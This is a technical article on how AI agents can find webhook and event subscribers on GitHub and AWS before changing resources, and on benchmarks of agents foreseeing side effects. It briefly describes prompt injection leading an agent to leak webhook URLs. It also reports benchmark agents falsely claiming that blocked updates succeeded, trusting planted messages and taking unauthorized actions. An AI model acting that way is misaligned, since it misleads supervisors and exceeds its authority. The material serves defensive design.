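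The call seems to have failed at other times as well. *Graph API Subscription list endpoint returns empty result* (Gazder) describes about 50 empty pages before the first subscription, which made the developer's applications exceed Graph's request limit. *subscription missed from listing* (ChenguangHe, 2022) describes a list from November 2022 that contained one subscription but was missing others that Graph returned by ID. These are forum posts, and Microsoft's confirmation covers only the June fault. ChenguangHe's case is the most worrying for an agent, because a partial list gives no sign that anything is missing.

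These reports suggest that, before relying on a list, the agent should look in it for a subscription it already knows exists. If that subscription is missing, the list isn't evidence that there are no other subscribers, and the agent should find out whether the call failed or the credential doesn't give access to the entry.

A recent subscription is a better test than an old one. Rin's list contained old entries, so a known subscription from the year before might have passed the check while the new ones were missing. If the list is supposed to cover everyone, the subscription should also belong to someone else, because the agent may be seeing only its own. Even then, finding one entry doesn't prove that the list is complete. On Graph, a company that records each subscription's ID at creation can do better by requesting every one individually, which still worked during the fault.

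An administrator can create inactive entries to test whether an agent's list is missing anything. GitHub lists inactive webhooks, so one on the organization should appear in the list but will send no messages. If it is missing, the agent may be connected through an OAuth app that can't see webhooks created by other people. On EventBridge, a disabled rule can serve as the test entry. Its name should include the region and the bus, such as `list-check-eu-west-1-records`, so that an agent can tell if it is searching in the wrong place. Adding a test entry to an S3 notification configuration isn't worth the risk, since every write replaces the whole configuration.

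### What wider read access exposes

The obvious remedy for most refusals is to give agents more read access. They could then avoid triggering subscribers by accident, and the administrator might not have to answer the same question before each change.

The main risk of listing webhooks is that a webhook's URL can act as a password. Anyone who reads the URL of a Slack incoming webhook in a list, for instance, can post messages in the channel. GitHub hides a webhook's signing secret but returns the URL in full.

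A fine-grained token with read access to webhooks can list webhooks and also open GitHub's record of past deliveries, which contains the messages GitHub sent and the replies. An organization webhook's record covers many repositories, so an agent with access to only one of them could use the record to read the text of an issue from another, private repository.

The list would be useful to an intruder even without any secrets in it. It gives the addresses of servers that accept messages from outside, including some internal systems the company never advertised. The `insecure_ssl` field shows where GitHub doesn't verify the receiving server's certificate, and GitHub warns that this makes interception possible. If a webhook has no signing secret, its server may accept forged messages, and a forged push to a deployment server could do as much harm as a real one.

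Agents are also more likely than most programs to leak what they read. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an issue or a document, and an agent that follows them might copy a webhook's URL into a public comment. The risk is highest for an agent that reads text from strangers and can also publish.

The case for direct access is therefore stronger on AWS than on GitHub. S3 configurations and EventBridge targets consist mostly of resource names, and knowing a function's name doesn't let anyone run it. A target can include a fixed message containing a secret, but this risk is small compared with that of an agent deleting thousands of files without knowing what the deletions will trigger. On GitHub, the full URLs and delivery records are good reasons to withhold the permission from an agent and give it the list another way.

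### A separate service that answers for the agent

A company can instead run a small inventory service with its own credential. The agent sends the name of a resource and the type of event it expects to cause, and the service makes the listing calls and removes anything sensitive before it replies. For the retailer's `price-list` repository, the reply to a question about pushes might look like this:

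```json
{
  "repository": "price-list",
  "event": "push",
  "checked_at": "2026-12-05T09:00:00Z",
  "levels": [
    {
      "level": "repository",
      "result": "complete",
      "subscribers": [
        {"id": "a1", "host": "tests.example.com", "owner": "test team"},
        {"id": "b7", "host": "deploy.example.com", "owner": "deployment team"}
      ]
    },
    {
      "level": "organization",
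      "result": "refused",
      "subscribers": null
    }
  ]
}
```

The service returns only the host from each URL, because secrets are usually in the path or query string. It returns `null` instead of an empty list for the organization's webhooks, so that a carelessly written program can't treat the refusal as "no subscribers".

GitHub's Agentic Workflows give the agent read-only permissions by default and leave writing to separate jobs, partly to limit the damage if the agent misbehaves or falls for a prompt injection. An inventory service applies the same separation to reads that are too sensitive for the agent. A team that doesn't want to run a service could instead add a job before the agent's job in the same workflow. That job would list the webhooks with a GitHub App token and pass only the redacted result to the agent.

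The service's credential can read webhooks across the whole organization, so an intruder who steals it gets all the URLs at once. Read access also allows the service to call the ping and test addresses, which its code must never do. Even with redacted answers, an intruder who controls an agent could map the company's systems by asking about one repository after another. The service should therefore answer only about resources that the agent may change, and log the questions.

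Redaction can hide what a webhook does. Two webhooks may go to the same host, one to `/log` and the other to `/deploy`, and without the paths the agent can't tell which one deploys code to production. The `owner` field would help, but someone at the company has to enter each owner by hand and update it when people change teams.

A service that caches its answers may also miss a webhook that someone added an hour ago, so the reply includes the time of the check. For a risky change, the agent should be able to force a new check.

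The service can list only what its credential allows, so its answers may also omit webhooks that an OAuth app created for the organization. Agents and supervisors may forget this when the answers are neatly formatted and come from an official company service. The service can also look for the inactive test webhook in every organization list and mark the result as unusable if that webhook is missing.

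## Subscribers that no list shows: other accounts, other tenants and outside services

Even an inventory service with an administrator's credential covers only the company's own accounts, and events often go to systems outside them. The receiving system may belong to another department, a business partner or a software vendor, none of which has to tell the sender what it does with an event. The sender usually knows only a detail or two about the receiver, such as an account number or a web address.

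Suppose a travel company keeps price sheets in an S3 bucket called `tour-prices`, and an agent deletes an old sheet for Alpine tours. A rule on the default bus forwards the event to the finance department's AWS account. An SNS topic sends copies to a hotel chain's account and to a web address at an automation service. A partner's website has no subscription but downloads the price sheets every hour.

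### A rule that forwards to another account's bus

When the agent lists the rules in its own account, it finds the forwarding rule with this target:

`arn:aws:events:eu-west-1:444455556666:event-bus/finance`

The twelve-digit number identifies the finance account. The agent also learns the region and the name of the bus, but it can't list the rules on that bus. To connect two accounts on AWS, the receiver edits its bus's permissions to accept the sender's events, and the sender creates a rule that targets that bus. The policy that AWS provides for the sender's role allows only one action, `events:PutEvents`, so the role can send events but can't read anything.

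The finance team may not know what its own rules will do either. A rule whose pattern omits the `account` field also matches events from other accounts, even if the rule was written before the accounts were connected. If the team wrote a rule for deletions in its own buckets but didn't name the account or the buckets, deleting the price sheet will trigger it.

AWS limits how far a forwarded event can go. If the finance account has a rule that sends the event on to a third account, AWS doesn't deliver it there. However, a function in the finance account can react by publishing a new event, which can be forwarded to other accounts.

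Since January 2025, EventBridge rules can also deliver events directly to a service in another account, without a second bus (*Amazon EventBridge announces direct delivery to cross-account targets*, 2025). AWS supports this for SQS queues, SNS topics, Lambda functions, Kinesis data streams and API Gateway APIs in the same region. The agent can infer more about the consequences from a target ARN that names a function called `recalculate-margins` than from one that names a bus called `finance`, though it still can't read the function's code.

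Another account may also have created rules on the company's own bus. According to AWS's *Permissions for event buses in Amazon EventBridge*, a bus owner can allow other accounts to create rules and targets there. These rules look like the owner's because their ARNs contain the owner's account number. The agent can find out which account created a rule by calling `DescribeRule`, which AWS says returns the creator's account number in a `CreatedBy` field. `ListRules` doesn't return that field.

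With the enhanced buses that InfoQ covered in October 2026, several accounts share one central bus, which may eventually make their subscribers easier to find. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EventBridge* already includes `subscriber` as a resource type. However, the edition for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud has no permission for listing subscribers, so an agent there may have to ask the bus's owner.

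### SNS subscriptions that other accounts own

SNS shows more, because a topic's list includes subscriptions that belong to other accounts. AWS's *ListSubscriptionsByTopic* gives the ARNs of the topic and the subscription, the protocol, the endpoint and the owner's account number for each subscription. In the sample response in AWS's *ListSubscriptions*, the owner's account number differs from the topic's.

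The travel company's topic has three subscriptions:

| Protocol | Endpoint | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| `sqs` | `arn:aws:sqs:eu-west-1:777788889999:rate-updates` | `777788889999` |
| `https` | `https://hooks.example.com/catch/81f3` | `111122223333` |
| `email` | `pricing@example.org` | `111122223333` |

The queue is in the hotel chain's account. The agent can see its name, but not which programs read it or what they do when a price sheet disappears.

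The other two subscriptions have the travel company's own account number, because its employees created them. The email address could still be a mailing list at a partner company. An agent that searches only the `Owner` field for unfamiliar account numbers would miss both outside recipients, so it should check the endpoints too.

If the list has `PendingConfirmation` in place of a subscription's ARN, as in a sample from AWS, the recipient hasn't confirmed the subscription and isn't receiving messages yet. The list also omits filters. Getting a subscription's filter takes a separate call to `GetSubscriptionAttributes`, which AWS may refuse when the subscription belongs to another account.

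### A web address with an automation service behind it

Automation services such as Zapier let people connect apps without writing code. An employee at the travel company used one to build a workflow that starts whenever a message reaches the `hooks.example.com` address. The workflow updates a spreadsheet, posts in the sales team's chat and emails 60 travel agents.

The hostname probably shows which automation service it is, but the rest of the address is only an identifier. The workflow's steps are stored in the employee's account with the service, and the employee can change them at any time without changing the address. A supervisor who checked the workflow last year can't assume it still does the same things.

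A delivery log doesn't help much with this, because it records only the first exchange. In a sample record from GitHub, the server replied "ok" with the success code 200 after 0.27 seconds. Automation services often reply before they run a workflow, so a success code may mean only that the service received the message.

EventBridge rules can call outside web addresses too, through an API destination. The rule's target list contains only the destination's ARN, so the agent needs to call `DescribeApiDestination` to get the address. On other platforms, even an administrator can't find out where events go. GitHub shows an app's webhook address only to the app's developer, and Salesforce doesn't expose outside programs that subscribe to its events.

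SaaS vendors can also send events into a customer's AWS account, and then neither company has a record of the whole route. According to AWS, only the vendor's account can get an audit record of the call that sends the event. That record identifies the event source but not the customer's event bus.

### A website that reads the bucket every hour

The partner's website has no subscription, so it can only be found in a record of who reads the bucket. CloudTrail can log the time of each read and the caller's identity and IP address, but only if someone has turned on data events for the bucket. If the same identity downloads the same files at five past every hour, it is almost certainly a program.

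The log doesn't record what the website does when a file is missing, and only the partner can say. The website might keep showing the old prices, remove the Alpine tours from sale or crash.

Some programs that read queues are easier to identify. EventBridge Pipes is an AWS feature that moves messages from a queue or stream to a target. An agent wouldn't find a pipe by listing the Lambda functions connected to the queue, but the pipe appears in CloudTrail entries as `pipes.amazonaws.com`.

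| Where the event or data goes | What the sender can find | What the other party has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A bus in another account | Account number, region, bus name, count of events forwarded | Which rules match and what their targets do |
| A service in another account | Account number, type of service, resource name | The function's code, or the readers of the queue |
| An SNS subscription in another account | Protocol, endpoint, owner's account number | What happens after the message arrives |
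| An automation service | Hostname and, where the platform logs deliveries, the first reply | The steps in the workflow |
| A website that polls | Identity, IP address and times, if someone logs reads | What the website does when the file has gone |

### Searching all of a company's accounts

The finance account belongs to the same company as the bucket, so somebody at the company can read the account's rules. Large companies often have a central team with read access to every account. An inventory tool can use that access to copy every account's settings into one database for the team to search.

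CloudQuery's *Finding Cross-Account AWS EventBridge Usage* describes a search of this kind. AWS had told customers that, from early 2023, new rules forwarding events to another account's bus would need an IAM role. James Barney, a CloudQuery user, wrote a query to find the affected buses. A customer testimonial in the post says the tool identified the impact on more than 100 accounts within five minutes of the notification and saved weeks of work.

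CloudQuery sells the tool and ends the post by offering a demo, so this is a vendor's success story. The post doesn't include the number of buses found or a check for any that the query missed. The five minutes probably don't include the time needed to connect the accounts and copy their settings. Still, the post includes the query, so a reader can check what it would find.

The query works from the receiving end. It searches each bus's policy for a twelve-digit account number followed by `:root`, which is how AWS policies usually refer to a whole account. In the travel company, it would return the finance bus if the bus's policy refers to the bucket's account in this form. It would miss several other arrangements:

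- A policy can admit every account in an organization at once, using the organization's ID instead of account numbers.
- It can also admit a single role, whose ARN doesn't end in `:root`.
- Since 2025, rules have been able to deliver directly to queues, topics and functions in other accounts, and these have no bus policy to search.
- The hotel chain's account isn't one of the company's accounts, so the database doesn't contain its settings.

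The query also returns some buses that it was meant to exclude. Its last line should drop policies that refer only to the bus's own account, but it drops nothing because it compares a bare account number with text that still ends in `:root`. Also, a policy proves only that a bus would accept events from another account, not that anyone sends them.

The sending end is the better place to start when tracing where a bucket's events go. The team can list the targets of every rule in every account and pick out those whose account number differs from the rule's. This finds both direct targets and event buses, including those in partners' accounts. For each target inside the company, the team can then read the receiving account's rules, topics or functions.

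Searching permissions can also help. If a queue, topic or function receives events directly from another account, AWS requires it to have a policy that allows the sender's role. Searching for roles that can send events to other buses is less reliable, because forwarding targets created before March 2023 can still work without a role.

Before a large deletion, the team should update the inventory or query the relevant accounts directly, because the inventory is cached and can be out of date.

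### Finding out who created a subscription

By default, CloudTrail logs the calls that create rules and add targets. AWS's sample record of a `PutRule` call includes the caller's identity, the time, the rule's name and its event pattern. The identity is often the most useful part, because a list of targets doesn't include anyone the agent can ask. AWS's *Logging and monitoring in Amazon SNS* describes similar records for changes to SNS subscriptions.

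The free event history covers only the past 90 days in one region. Many subscriptions are years old, so the record of their creation exists only if someone had already set up a trail to store it.

According to AWS, CloudTrail doesn't log when someone confirms an SNS subscription by clicking the link in an email, or when someone unsubscribes without signing in. The agent should therefore use the topic's current list to see which subscriptions are active, and use CloudTrail to look for the people who created them.

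Infrastructure code often goes back further. Many companies keep every version of it in a repository, so the commit history may show who added a subscription and why. An agent can search these repositories for several things:

- The resource type `AWS::Events::EventBusPolicy`, which AWS provides for opening a bus to other accounts in CloudFormation.
- The resource type `aws:cloudwatch/eventTarget:EventTarget`, which can forward events to another account, as Pulumi's *Configure AWS EventBridge Targets* describes.
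- The account numbers and hostnames that the agent found in its lists.
- The name of the bucket.

Searching code for the bucket's name is the best chance of finding a poller before the change. An hourly script that contains `tour-prices` will appear in the search results even though it isn't in any list of subscriptions. The search will miss subscriptions created by hand, programs in repositories the agent can't read, and code that assembles the bucket's name from several parts. It can also return code that nobody deployed.

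### Evidence from earlier events

If someone has deleted price sheets before, the records of those deletions may show where the events went.

Every minute, EventBridge sends metrics to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, including how many events matched each rule and how many times each rule invoked a target. If the forwarding rule ran 3,200 times last month, the travel company knows that the rule is in use, but not how many of the finance account's rules matched the events. AWS's *Monitoring Amazon EventBridge* warns that EventBridge delivers metrics on a best-effort basis and that they aren't a complete account of activity. EventBridge sends the `Invocations` metric only when it isn't zero, so a gap may mean either that the rule didn't run or that a data point was lost.

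The AWS bill may also help a supervisor find a forwarding rule. AWS charges the sending account for events that go to another account's bus, at the rate for custom events, so an unexplained charge could come from such a rule. However, a company that publishes its own events pays the same type of charge.

Event bus logs have much more detail. AWS announced them in July 2025 in *Amazon EventBridge now supports enhanced logging for improved observability*. A sample record of a failed delivery in AWS's *Monitor and debug event-driven applications with new Amazon EventBridge logging* includes the rule's ARN, the target's ARN, the role and the error message. An agent could identify the target from such a record even if it had no permission to list targets.

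Logging is off by default, so the logs cover only events that arrived after somebody turned it on. The log level matters as well. Besides `OFF`, AWS's *Configuring logs for Amazon EventBridge event buses* lists three levels:

| Level | What EventBridge records | Use when looking for subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| `ERROR` | Failed and delayed deliveries | Finds only subscribers that had a problem |
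| `INFO` | The same, plus matched rules and successful deliveries | Finds subscribers that work normally |
| `TRACE` | Every step, including each delivery attempt | Adds detail about retries |

An empty log at the `ERROR` level is therefore not evidence of how many subscribers the bus has. An empty log at `INFO` is better evidence that there are none, but not proof. According to AWS's *What Amazon EventBridge logs for event buses*, EventBridge doesn't log an event from an AWS service if the event matches no rule. It also doesn't log events that match only managed rules, which AWS services create for their own use, and it may occasionally lose a record.

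A record of successful delivery has limits too. One of AWS's sample records reports success with the status code 202, which means "accepted". The delivery took 183 milliseconds, but the function that received the event could run for several more minutes and then fail. When the target is the finance bus, the log in the sender's account shows nothing beyond that bus.

The supervisor should consider the side effects of logging before turning it on. The option to include event details can copy sensitive data into the logs. AWS also advises against storing the logs in a bucket that sends events to EventBridge, because this can disrupt log delivery. The travel company therefore shouldn't store them in `tour-prices`.

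In May 2026, AWS (2026) added optional CloudTrail logging of `PutEvents`, the call that programs use to publish their own events, which can help trace onward recipients. Suppose a function in the travel company's account receives the deletion event and publishes a new event called `Price Withdrawn`. CloudTrail would record the function's role, the bus and the type of event, but hide the event's contents. The agent could then look up the rules on that bus and continue the search.

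This logging is much less useful across accounts, because CloudTrail sends the record only to the account that made the call. Forwarding from one bus to another can involve up to four accounts: the original caller, the owner of the first bus, the owner of the rule and the owner of the second bus. The caller gets a record if its logging is on. The rule's owner gets one only if the event crosses to another region, and neither bus's owner gets one.

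### Asking the owners

None of these methods shows what the receiving system will do, but the supervisor can use the clues to find someone to ask. The company's central cloud team can match an account number to a department, and an audit record may identify the employee who set up the automation workflow. If that employee has left, whoever administers the company's account with the automation service can probably open the workflow.

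A specific question gets a better answer than "Do you use our data?" For the finance bus, the agent can prepare a sample deletion event. The finance team can test it against its own patterns with `TestEventPattern` and report which rules match and what they do, without giving the agent access to its account. The hotel chain should get a plain description of the change and the question "What does your system do when a price sheet disappears?"

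The owners may not know the full answer. The finance team might know that a function recalculates profit margins but not that another team reads the results. A partner may refuse to describe its systems or not reply before the deletion is due. To reach the owners of pollers that nobody has identified, the supervisor can announce the planned deletion to everyone with access to the bucket, but an owner who has changed jobs may not see the announcement.

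### Estimating how many subscribers are still missing

You can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many subscribers are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

Suppose the travel company searches its infrastructure code and finds 12 subscribers to its price events. It then checks three months of event bus and delivery logs and finds 9. Six subscribers are on both lists.

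The number of different subscribers found is 12 + 9 − 6 = 15. To estimate the total, the company can start with the logs. The code search had found 6 of the 9 subscribers in the logs, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all subscribers, its 12 results imply a total of 18:

12 × 9 ÷ 6 = 18

The company has therefore seen 15 of about 18 subscribers and is probably missing about three. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The Chapman estimator, a standard correction for small samples, gives 17.6, with an approximate 95% range that extends up to 22, so anywhere from zero to seven subscribers could be missing.

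The estimate depends heavily on the overlap between the lists:

| Subscribers on both lists | Subscribers seen | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | 27 | 10 |
| 6 | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| 8 | 13 | 13.5 | 0.5 |

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, which means that a subscriber in the code is no more likely than any other to appear in the logs. In practice, the lists are often related. A busy, well-maintained system probably has its subscription in code and also receives events every week, while a forgotten one that somebody set up by hand may be in neither source. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, which makes the estimate too low. If the true total were 18 but 8 subscribers appeared on both lists, the company would estimate 13.5 and think it had found nearly all of them, when it was missing five.

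Two lists that draw on the same source are worse still. If the company compared its inventory with a spreadsheet copied from it, nearly every entry would match and the estimated number missing would be close to zero. Comparing a record of what people set up with a record of what received events is better.

Errors can also make the estimate too high. If the code identifies a subscriber by its team's name and the logs identify it by an account number, the company may count one subscriber as two, which reduces the overlap and inflates the total. Lists that each cover a different part, such as one region, also overlap too little. Both lists should cover the same resources over the same period, because a subscriber that someone removed last month could appear in the logs but not in the current code.

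The estimate covers only subscribers that both methods could have found. The partner's website can't appear in the delivery log, because nobody delivers anything to it, and its code is in the partner's own repository. The 60 travel agents behind the automation service aren't in either source. The estimated three missing subscribers therefore don't include the website or the travel agents, which would be uncounted even if the two lists matched perfectly.

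## How well agents foresee effects they cannot see

In tests on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests, equipment and staff accounts, agents predicted the effects of their changes badly unless they could read the rules of the particular system they were changing. An agent that can't get a full list of subscribers might otherwise rely on what language models have learned about how business software usually behaves to predict what its change will set off.

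### The clearance that dropped

World of Workflows, the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, runs on a free ServiceNow sandbox filled with mock data. The sandbox has over 4,000 business rules, which are scripts that run when a record changes, and 55 workflows, which carry out longer processes. The agent gets tools for reading and changing records but no description of the workflows.

In the main example, an agent has to assign two assets, D and E, to User X. One constraint forbids giving anyone an asset that requires a higher clearance level than they have. Both assets require exactly X's level, so both assignments look safe. But assigning D gives X more than three assets, which triggers a workflow that lowers X's clearance by one level. That change triggers a second workflow, which removes any asset X is no longer cleared for. If the agent then assigns E, it breaks the constraint, even though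 both calls returned success.

The benchmark has 234 tasks of four kinds:

- In 50 agentic tasks, the agent completes a job of about 13 steps while keeping to a stated constraint.
- In 50 constraint tasks, the model reads the record of a finished job and identifies the constraint that was broken and the action responsible.
- In 67 audit prediction tasks, the model predicts the database changes that a series of actions will cause.
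- In 67 action prediction tasks, the model works backwards from the database changes to the actions.

The researchers ran the agentic tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent got only ordinary tool responses, and the four models finished 22% to 38% of the tasks but only 2% to 8% without breaking a constraint. In the other, the agent also got a log of the database changes after each action, and the second range rose to 14% to 30%. With 50 tasks, 2% is a single task, so the raw numbers are easier to judge:

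| Model | Finished, no log | Finished with no constraint broken, no log | Finished, with log | Finished with no constraint broken, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 3 | 21 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 2 | 29 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 | 4 | 18 | 7 |

Without the log, the models together finished 59 tasks and broke a constraint in 49 of them. The log helped every model, but Opus gained only three clean results, which could be chance. The 50 tasks are variations on ten templates, so they provide less evidence than 50 unrelated tasks would. The researchers also told the agents to follow the listed steps in order, so an agent couldn't avoid breaking a constraint by skipping to the final result.

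The log is only indirect evidence that listing subscribers would help, because it arrived after each action. Before assigning E, an agent that read the log could learn that X's clearance had dropped, but it couldn't have prevented the drop. The researchers didn't test a list of workflows, which would have come before the action. The effects were also internal to ServiceNow. If a webhook had sent the change to an outside server, the log wouldn't have included what that server did.

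Even with the log, the models broke a constraint in 47 of the 84 tasks they finished. They lost track of records that changed several times, and they generally didn't try to undo a violation. No model recognized the tasks that were impossible to complete within the constraints, although the prompt asked models to report them. The log also roughly tripled GPT-5.1's cost per task, from $0.14 to $0.41.

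### Guessing the side effects

The audit prediction tasks test foresight more directly, because the model must answer before it sees any result. The score is the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of distinct changes that the model predicted or that happened. If an action causes ten changes and the model predicts five, three of them correctly, it scores 3 out of 12, or 25%.

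GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. The models did best on user accounts, where they scored above 50%, and poorly on knowledge bases and catalogue items. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 predicted far too few changes. For example, a model might predict that a new incident report will change the incident table but miss the entry that ServiceNow also adds to a metrics table. In one sample record, a single update made 88 changes in four tables.

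Gupta and colleagues divide the failures into three gaps. Models confuse names with identifiers, they have no working picture of how the system responds to an action, and they don't trace consequences through several steps. In the action prediction tasks, 73.5% of the errors in user IDs came from giving a username instead. This confusion matters even when an agent has a list of subscribers, because searching the list for a username would miss every entry that identifies the user by ID.

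An agent can also imagine the outcome in more detail before it acts. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), a study in a simulated household, concludes that much of the value of this comes from restating what the agent already knows. An agent that has never read about the clearance workflow has no knowledge of it to restate. The study also warns that an agent may trust an optimistic simulation and cause side effects in a real system.

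### Reading the rules first

Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at ServiceNow, came much closer to testing a list in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*. They built CascadeBench, in which one action starts a chain of three to seven business rules on a live ServiceNow system. The tables are invented, so a model can't rely on having seen them in training. The model must again predict the changes, but the score leaves out timestamps and system identifiers, which nobody could be expected to guess.

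The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the model got no rules. In the second, it could look them up with up to 15 tool calls, without carrying out the action. In the third, the prompt contained every relevant rule. The scores are percentages:

| Model | No rules | Looks up the rules | Gets all the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 32 | 40 |
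| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 31 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 30 | 38 |

Looking up the rules roughly tripled the scores. The difference was larger for effects that spread to other tables, which most resemble the effects of a subscription. In a smaller analysis of 37 cases, which checked only whether the model named the right table and field, Opus 4.6 scored 4% on these effects without the rules and the other three models scored zero. When they could look up the rules, all four scored between 62% and 65%.

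A subscriber list would probably help less than this, because a ServiceNow business rule contains the code that will run, whereas a webhook entry gives only an address.

The gain also depends on the agent having permission to read the rules. Nair and colleagues note that if access controls prevent this, the agent does no better than a model that guesses. An agent whose credentials let it change a resource but not list its subscribers is in the same position.

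Even when given all the rules, the models were poor at predicting later changes in long chains. In two chains examined by hand, the model predicted 75% to 85% of the changes made by the first two rules, but only 4% to 11% of those made by later rules. In one of these chains, the action marked an invoice as fully matched, and the fifth rule created a payment record, which the model missed although the rule was in its prompt. The model also tended to assume that each rule changes one record, even when the code looped through a whole set of records.

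Newer models may well get better at following long chains, because that depends on reasoning, but better reasoning won't supply a company's own rule that the agent has never read. The researchers' retest of the World of Workflows prediction tasks fits this view. On single actions without lookups, Sonnet 4.6 scored 32%, slightly below Sonnet 4.5's 36%. Lookups raised Sonnet 4.6's score to 44% and Opus 4.6's from 40% to 45%. By the fifth action in a series, however, both 4.6 models scored below 20% even with lookups.

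Another option is to train a model on records of past changes, which is close to what Gupta and colleagues recommend. Nair and colleagues tried this with three open-weight models. One scored 92% on systems like those in its training data but only 41% on CascadeBench, even though it was given the rules in both tests. The untrained version scored 38% on CascadeBench. Most companies' systems would differ less from the training data than CascadeBench does, since all its tables are new. But past records also lack any subscriptions added since, so a trained model is a poor substitute for a current list.

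### Tests with newer models

All the models in these experiments now have successors. The most recent relevant benchmark, *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, October 2026), tested 19 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Era by Eon is a product that simulates a company's business systems, and the benchmark uses ten of them, including Salesforce, Jira and Slack. The agents handled ordinary requests, some of which contained traps such as false messages or confidential data next to the answer. Reviewers found violations in 40% of the runs that ended with an answer (918 of 2,304). The four best models had violations in 22% to 24% of their runs.

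The benchmark doesn't test event-triggered effects. A gateway between the agent and the simulated systems blocks every change, so no event occurs and no subscriber can react. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the newest models foresee hidden effects better than earlier ones.

Two of its findings matter for an agent that investigates subscribers. The most common violation was a false claim about an action or a record, which occurred in 290 runs. In one task, the gateway rejected an update to a patient's allergy record, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent told the clinic that the record was updated. A supervisor who reads "I checked all the webhooks" should therefore check the tool log for the listing calls. The agents also trusted chat messages too readily. Planted Slack messages claimed that a solved support ticket was open again, and 16 of the 19 models repeated the claim in at least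 one run, although the ticket system contradicted it. A colleague's old message that a webhook "isn't used any more" could mislead an agent in the same way.

Agents make mistakes even when the consequences are visible. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, up to GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The prompt contained the complete starting state, so a model asked to move a meeting could see that outside partners were attending. In tasks built around such knock-on effects, the models took an unauthorized action, such as sending the partners unrequested invitations, in 6.5% of runs. When the request was ambiguous, the rate was 38.8%, although the prompt told the models to ask a question instead of guessing. An agent with an incomplete subscriber list may also go ahead without asking, unless its software requires it to stop.

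Well-known accidents don't help measure the danger from subscribers. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarizes three, at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. In each, an agent deleted a production database directly, and no notification or webhook spread the harm. Accidents that spread through subscribers may be rare, or they may be harder to recognize because the damage appears in a different system from the one the agent changed.

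### Learning the rules by trial

Gupta and colleagues also propose that agents take "probe actions", small changes that test a guess about what triggers a workflow. In the clearance example, an agent could assign spare assets to a test user and watch the clearance level. This is safe in their sandbox, where cleanup functions delete each task's data.

Trying out a change on a live system affects real subscribers. Nair and colleagues give the example of raising a ticket's priority to the highest level, which assigns the ticket to someone, starts a deadline timer, sends a notification and creates an escalation record. An agent that tried this to learn the rules could call an engineer away from other work. It could then lower the priority, but it couldn't recall the notification. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, one system may support undo while another has already sent a message.

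The agent might not learn much from the trial either. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes an invoice update in which a database trigger adds a notification while every interface completes normally. To notice the notification, the agent would need to read a log of database changes, which wouldn't cover outside systems. A trial that reaches a supplier's server through a webhook can therefore disturb the supplier without showing the agent what the server did.

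One trial also tests only one case. The clearance workflow lowers a user's level only when the user has more than three assets, so an agent that assigned a single asset to a new test user would see no effect and might conclude that assignments are safe. Other rules depend on an amount, a region or a customer type, and an agent that doesn't know the conditions can't choose the right trials.

A copy of the system is a better place to experiment. *Planarian* (2026) argues that agents need a way to branch and roll back their environment, so that they can try alternatives without the effects interfering with one another. Rollback can restore a file or a database record, but it cannot recall an email that a subscriber has already sent.

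The supervisor must therefore deal with the copy's subscriptions before the first trial. If the copy still has the production webhook addresses, its events will go to the production servers. Deleting the webhooks prevents that, but then the trial covers only the platform's internal rules. The supervisor can instead replace each address with that of a test server that records what it receives. The agent can then see which webhooks fire and what data they send. The supervisor can also show those messages to the owners of the real servers and ask what would happen next.

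## Deciding whether to go ahead with an incomplete list

Even after the listing calls, questions to owners and trials on a copy, part of the list is usually still missing when the supervisor has to decide whether to go ahead. The decision is easier if the agent always reports its findings in the same form and the supervisor has a rule for acting on them.

### What the agent should report

Approval prompts often show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 31 of 290 incident reports partly to such prompts. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script. The prompt "Delete 40,000 objects" likewise omits that a program may close insurance claims in response.

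This is how the agent could report on the insurer's planned deletion from the bucket `claims-archive`:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Delete 40,000 scanned letters; versioning is off, so S3 keeps no old copies |
| Expected events | 40,000 deletions, each sent to one SNS topic and to EventBridge |
| Expected deliveries | 240,000, to six subscribers |
| Lists read in full | Notification configuration, topic subscriptions, rules on the default bus |
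| Not visible | Readers of the audit queue, anything the two functions start, programs that poll the bucket |
| Credential | Role `archive-cleanup` in account `111122223333`, region `eu-west-1` |
| Time of reading | 5 December 2026, 09:00 UTC |

| Subscriber | Likely effect of each event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claims function | Closes a claim, may message a customer | Function's name |
| Billing function | Payment | Function's name |
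| Records manager | Message to a person | Email address |
| Audit queue | Unknown | No list of its readers |
| Search index | Record only | Owner's description |
| Log | Record only | Type of target |

On a code host, the effects would more often be a build or a deployment. If the evidence fits several effects, the agent should enter the most serious one. The evidence column matters because a function called `billing` might charge customers or only update a spreadsheet. Recording the credential and time lets an administrator repeat the search with wider access and see how old the results are.

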